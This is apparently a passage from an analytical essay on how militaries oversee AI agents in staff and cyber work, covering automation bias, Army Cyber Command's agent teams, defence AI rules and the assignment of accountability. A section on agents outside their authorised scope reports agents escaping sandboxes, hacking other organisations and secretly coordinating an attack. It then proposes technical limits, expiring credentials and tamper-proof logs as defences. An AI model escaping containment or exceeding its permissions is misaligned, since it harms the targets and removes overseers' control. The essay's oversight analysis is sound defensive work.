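A reviewer with plenty of time may still accept a wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that for this reason, putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Bode adds that people defer to machines more under pressure and stress, which are normal in war.

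Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the results.

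A short introductory course might therefore make staff more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. The experiment does not prove this, because the researchers compared people whose knowledge already differed rather than training them. The participants were also members of the public, who faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft.

The evidence about officers is thinner and mostly concerns their attitudes. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed students at American war colleges and reported in 2023 that officers might support adopting AI-enhanced weapons they did not trust. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, but an officer who expresses doubts in a survey may still accept a program's answer when tired.

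A unit can test how well its own reviewers catch mistakes. It could add a few findings it knows to be false to the normal queue and count how many the reviewers approve, provided the system blocks any resulting action. If they approve most of these, the unit should not rely on their approval to prevent mistakes.

### Army Cyber Command's agents

US Army Cyber Command has given one of the most detailed public accounts of how a military organisation oversees its agents. Nearly all of it comes from conference remarks by the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank. The account is good evidence of how the command wants to work, but much weaker evidence of how well the arrangement performs.

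In April 2026 the command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten civilians and service members led by a lieutenant colonel. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026) reports that members of the command had visited specialists on the West Coast and concluded that a small group should work on AI full time. The task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that mimicked people's work. It also helps the rest of the command with smaller jobs, such as writing situation reports.

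Each agent has a work role that the Army already uses for people, such as developer, data engineer, host analyst (who examines individual computers) or exploitation analyst (who studies how to get into a target's network). According to Eubank, quoted in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), each agent has a job qualification record and trains to the same standard as a person. It then carries out a mission while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, people teach it the right way and it retrains.

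Army Cyber Command's AI agents first work in a sandbox, where their actions should not affect anything outside it. Over time, people have let them work on the Army's own network, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. In August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", as well as agents that play the attacker in exercises. By October it had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, though the whole team was not necessarily at work.

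Every team of agents checks in daily with a team of people, who review its work and retrain it if necessary. Leaders also meet every day to set the agents' limits and decide whether a person or an agent should be responsible for each risk. In August Eubank said that people were still responsible for every risk. According to Ceder, a reporter at Military Times, a governance board decides which tasks an agent may perform unsupervised. Eubank said in October that all work still had a human in the loop, but that the command wanted to loosen the limits gradually.

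Most of this is task allocation. The command gives each agent a role, and the board gives permission one task at a time. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes a planned tool that would use AI to send "the right task to the right expert". In EIN Presswire's *Speed as a Weapon* (2026), an Army captain explains that a program called NimbusAI lets soldiers assess a threat the software has already identified instead of digging through data. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) describes a similar division of work for soldiers who test the Army's own defences. A tool called GHOSTCREW predicts routes of attack and recommends responses, and the soldiers make the final decision.

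Joint work seems to happen mainly between missions. Correcting an agent or changing its limits resembles the last step of Sol's cycle, in which analysts changed the agents' policies. The person who watches a mission might also redirect the agent, but the command has said little in public about what that person can see or change while the agent is working. A daily meeting suits an agent that lists weaknesses to fix, but it would be much too infrequent for the attack on the power companies, where each discovery changed the next question.

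When an agent is given a human role, such as host analyst, everyone in the command knows what it is supposed to do. But a qualification designed for people does not test the abilities that every trained analyst is assumed to have, so an agent could pass without having them. An essay in War on the Rocks, by a writer who has led military cyber missions, illustrates this with results from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Few people who could do the first task would fail the second. The essay recommends qualifying agents on individual tasks, which would be safer than inferring from one success that an agent can do the rest of the job.

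Eubank also claims that an agent can complete in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. Ceder reports no details of the work or its accuracy, so this remains the command's own claim. If it is correct, checking becomes harder. Six months is about 1,040 working hours, so even a reviewer who could check the work 20 times faster than an officer could do it would need 52 hours. In the 16 working hours before the agent finished its next batch, the reviewer could check less than a third of the first.

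The command now has to decide how far agents may act on what they find. Project Griffin is an Army effort to build agents that respond to attacks on the Army's network. MeriTalk (2026) reports that its first awards would cover responses within limits that human operators have set. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told AFCEA that the agents would respond alongside a person, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions. Eubank asked whether people were ready to let an agent take action.

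### Agents outside their authorised scope

Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents had strayed, but several AI companies had also expected their agents to stay contained. DefenseScoop reported that the command announced its task force after a series of disclosures that companies' agents had escaped their sandboxes and hacked other organisations.

METR investigated one of these cases in August 2026 and found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and joined the same attack. In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model tested with its cyber safeguards switched off had attacked targets outside its authorised scope in a simulation. Eubank says his command has avoided the large commercial models, partly because of their cost. Its agents may therefore behave differently, but an agent that can attack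 one network has many of the skills it needs to attack another.

Telling an agent to stay within scope is therefore not enough. A separate program should control which machines the agent can reach and which commands it can run, as Sol's policy software did. The agent should have passwords only for its current job, and they should expire. Before the agent starts work, someone should test whether it can get past these limits.

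The logs need similar protection. Investigators can't rely on a log after an incident if the agent could have edited it, so the unit should store it elsewhere. The log should record the agent's commands, its messages to other agents and any attempt to cross a limit. The unit should also examine the agents' logs together. One agent may search for a password while another tests a connection, and neither action looks alarming until someone sees that the first agent passed the password to the second. Nobody can read all of this as it happens, so when agents cross certain limits, a program has to stop them and call a person.

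### The rules now in force

The best-known US rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Designers must build both kinds so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any decision to use force. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons that the policy does not exempt, first before development and again before they enter service.

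The directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes and corrects an Army colonel who made this mistake in 2021. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the policy when the Pentagon issued the current version in 2023, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. The US has deliberately left "appropriate" undefined because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

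The directive does not cover most of the software discussed so far. The 2023 text excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so a program that writes a supply estimate and an agent that isolates a server are clearly outside it. Systems that find targets and propose attacks, such as Agent Network, are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds it unclear where such agents fall in the directive's categories. A commander might formally select every target, but software would have determined which targets the commander saw.

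The policy may soon change. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that it ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) adds that the department must adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

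MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It treats code from an AI system as unverified and requires a person to approve changes to functions critical for safety or security. Developers remain fully accountable for the code, and software teams must record which models and versions they used. The instruction would cover an agent that helps write a program for a headquarters, but not the judgement in an intelligence estimate.

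The department's broader principles for responsible AI apply to such work, but they come from a 2021 memo and are not binding in the same way. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent the whole department. But monitoring is hard to add late because developers have to build the logs it depends on.

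British policy covers AI throughout defence. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles require clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and defined means of human control throughout their use. The ministry also rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets out how defence organisations must apply the principles. However, Bode finds that an earlier British concept note divides work according to what people and machines each do best, the reasoning behind Fitts's list. A unit could follow that guidance and still overlook what people and agents need from each other.

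NATO members agreed in 2021 on six principles for using AI and revised their AI strategy in 2024. The principles call for clear human responsibility, traceable systems, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They apply to more than weapons, but each country has to implement them itself.

Under the international law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' war crimes if the commander knew or had reason to know about them and did not take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine does not fit software well, because a program cannot commit a crime or be punished. A court would more naturally ask whether the commander personally broke the law, for example by approving an attack without taking feasible precautions to protect civilians. Just Security treats the commander's liability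 as unsettled when a weapon acts after the original target has changed.

Most staff errors would not be war crimes, but a military inquiry may still look for negligence or a failure to follow orders if, for example, an agent disconnects the wrong server and a convoy runs out of fuel. The inquiry would depend heavily on what the unit had written down about who was allowed to do what.

### Four views of control

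Since the rules leave much of this open, people disagree about what control over a machine should involve. The debate has mostly been about weapons, but the main positions also lead to different ways of running a headquarters.

Supporters of meaningful human control want a person who understands the situation to decide about the use of force and to be able to stop it. In staff work, this would mean that nothing important takes effect unless somebody understands it and has a real chance to prevent it. The standard is attractive because it rules out the 18-second approval. However, "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, and a UN group of experts on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) also objects that the idea assumes machines with little autonomy and leads people to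 micromanage them.

In the review example, three people can properly check the output of three agents, so a unit that required such control for every finding would have to switch off the other 17. This might be right for choosing targets, but it would lose most of the benefit of software that sorts network traffic.

Hepworth and colleagues propose that people concentrate on command while machines carry out more of the detailed control. The commander would state the purpose, decide how much risk is acceptable and set limits. They base this on Australian doctrine, in which responsibility, authority and accountability belong to the commander. The War on the Rocks essay goes further and urges the US military to command agents as subordinates. Commanders have always directed more people than they could watch, and mission command is their established way of doing so.

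Mission command relies on subordinates who understand what their commander wants, can object to a bad order, and must answer for ignoring a good one. An agent may appear to do the first, but nobody can hold it accountable. The essayist accepts this and concludes that commanders must own every risk. They would then carry full responsibility for subordinates whose behaviour is harder to predict. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. The essayist's own evidence comes from a hobby project in which agents look for underpriced computer hardware, and he may buy a bad graphics card if they misunderstand his intent.

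Bode sees agency, the capacity to make choices and act, as distributed between the person and the machine and developing through their interaction. This describes the river-crossing example well, because the answer came from exchanges among the analyst, the planner and the agent. It also gives an investigator reason to examine the data and the screen design as well as the last person to press a button.

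If everyone contributed to a decision, everyone can blame somebody else. Bode's account helps explain how the decision came about, but a commander still has to assign responsibility for it. A ship's captain, for example, may have to answer for a collision even though several officers and a faulty display contributed to it.

The remaining position is that a person need not control a system at the moment it acts. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers because the computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they could. The Navy instructs them in its manual to stay "out of the loop" while closely monitoring the launch. Kahn stresses that the person remains responsible. Pugh has a similar concern about cyber defence, where people could not respond to thousands of automated attacks one by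 one.

A catapult launch, however, is a brief event that engineers can test many times, and nobody is trying to deceive the computer, as an attacker on a network would. The situation may also change after a person has authorised the action. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is uncertain whether the brigade's approval still covers searching for them one at a time.

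The same could happen in a headquarters. Suppose an officer lets an agent isolate "all infected machines" when there are three, and an hour later the agent counts 40. Those 40 may include machines the headquarters needs to direct an operation. The officer could have kept the agent from isolating them all by limiting the permission to five machines and 15 minutes, beyond which it would have to ask again. Letting an agent act without a person's control at that moment is much easier to defend when the permission has such limits.

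### Who answers for a joint mistake

Suppose an agent isolates a server at 03:00, and the supply section loses contact with a convoy for 40 minutes. The commander had allowed the agent to isolate any machine not on a protected list. The network section had moved the convoy's message service to that server the day before but had not updated the list. An analyst had told the agent to widen its search, which led it to the server. The team that qualified the agent had never tested it with an out-of-date list.

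The analyst had no reason to think that the protected list was wrong. Unless she ignored a warning, the unit should not treat the mistake as her fault. She could easily be blamed anyway, because she took the last human action before it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

The unit can avoid much of this argument by assigning responsibilities in writing before the agent starts work:

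| Who | Answers for | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The agent's limits and the risk of letting it act | The signed permission, with its expiry time |
| Qualification team | Whether the tests covered the conditions of use | Test results, including failures |
| Network section | The protected list | A record of each change and its date |
| Analyst | Her instructions to the agent and her response to warnings | The log of what she saw, changed and approved |

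The commander answers for the overall result because only the commander could accept the risk, and the others answer for their own parts. Nobody should have to answer for an action they lacked the time, information or authority to prevent. If the commander wants the analyst to be responsible for isolating servers, the unit has to show her the relevant information before any server is isolated and give her time to refuse.

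### Choosing how to oversee the work

An overseer has four main ways of staying involved, and can use different ones for different parts of the same investigation:

| Choice | Suits work in which | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each output | Actions are few, hard to reverse and able to wait | Reviewers run out of time or defer to the machine |
| Set limits beforehand | The agent must act at once, and someone can say in advance what is safe | The situation may change after someone sets the limits |
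| Take part throughout | The question changes during the work | It occupies a person fully and makes that person less independent |
| Audit afterwards | Mistakes are small and easy to correct | The audit finds harm only after it has happened |

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) arrange a similar range of choices on a five-level scale of autonomy. When software only gathers data or makes recommendations, they want people to question its assumptions. Once it carries out tasks itself, they consider passive monitoring inadequate and call for fixed points at which a person must intervene. For the most autonomous systems, they rely on testing before use and on limits in doctrine. They also recommend auditable decision logs and compulsory checkpoints when a situation escalates. They argue persuasively that the risk comes from weaker human engagement, not from autonomy alone, but they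 don't test the scheme. Like the older scales, theirs doesn't show when an agent needs constant contact with an analyst because the question keeps changing.

The unit with 20 agents and three reviewers could combine all four choices. Suppose its 600 findings in one hour consist of 560 routine watchlist matches, 30 temporary blocks on office computers, and ten requests to isolate machines that support an operation. One reviewer spends the whole hour working with an agent on an investigation because the attacker keeps changing methods, which leaves the other two reviewers with 120 minutes between them.

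The reviewers spend five minutes on each of the ten requests, or 50 minutes in all, because the requested actions could do the most harm. They audit a random 5% of the watchlist matches, which is 28 findings and takes 56 minutes. The agents may block office computers without asking, but only for ten minutes at a time and no more than 30 an hour. The reviewers use their last 14 minutes to check seven of those blocks.

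The three reviewers have checked only 45 findings, half as many as if all of them had worked through the queue. But they have looked at every request that could have disrupted an operation, and one of them has followed the investigation closely enough to take it over. If a second investigation begins, one of the two reviewers on the queue will have to leave it, and the other won't have time to handle all the requests. The commander should decide beforehand whether the agents will then wait, call another officer, or isolate some machines without approval.
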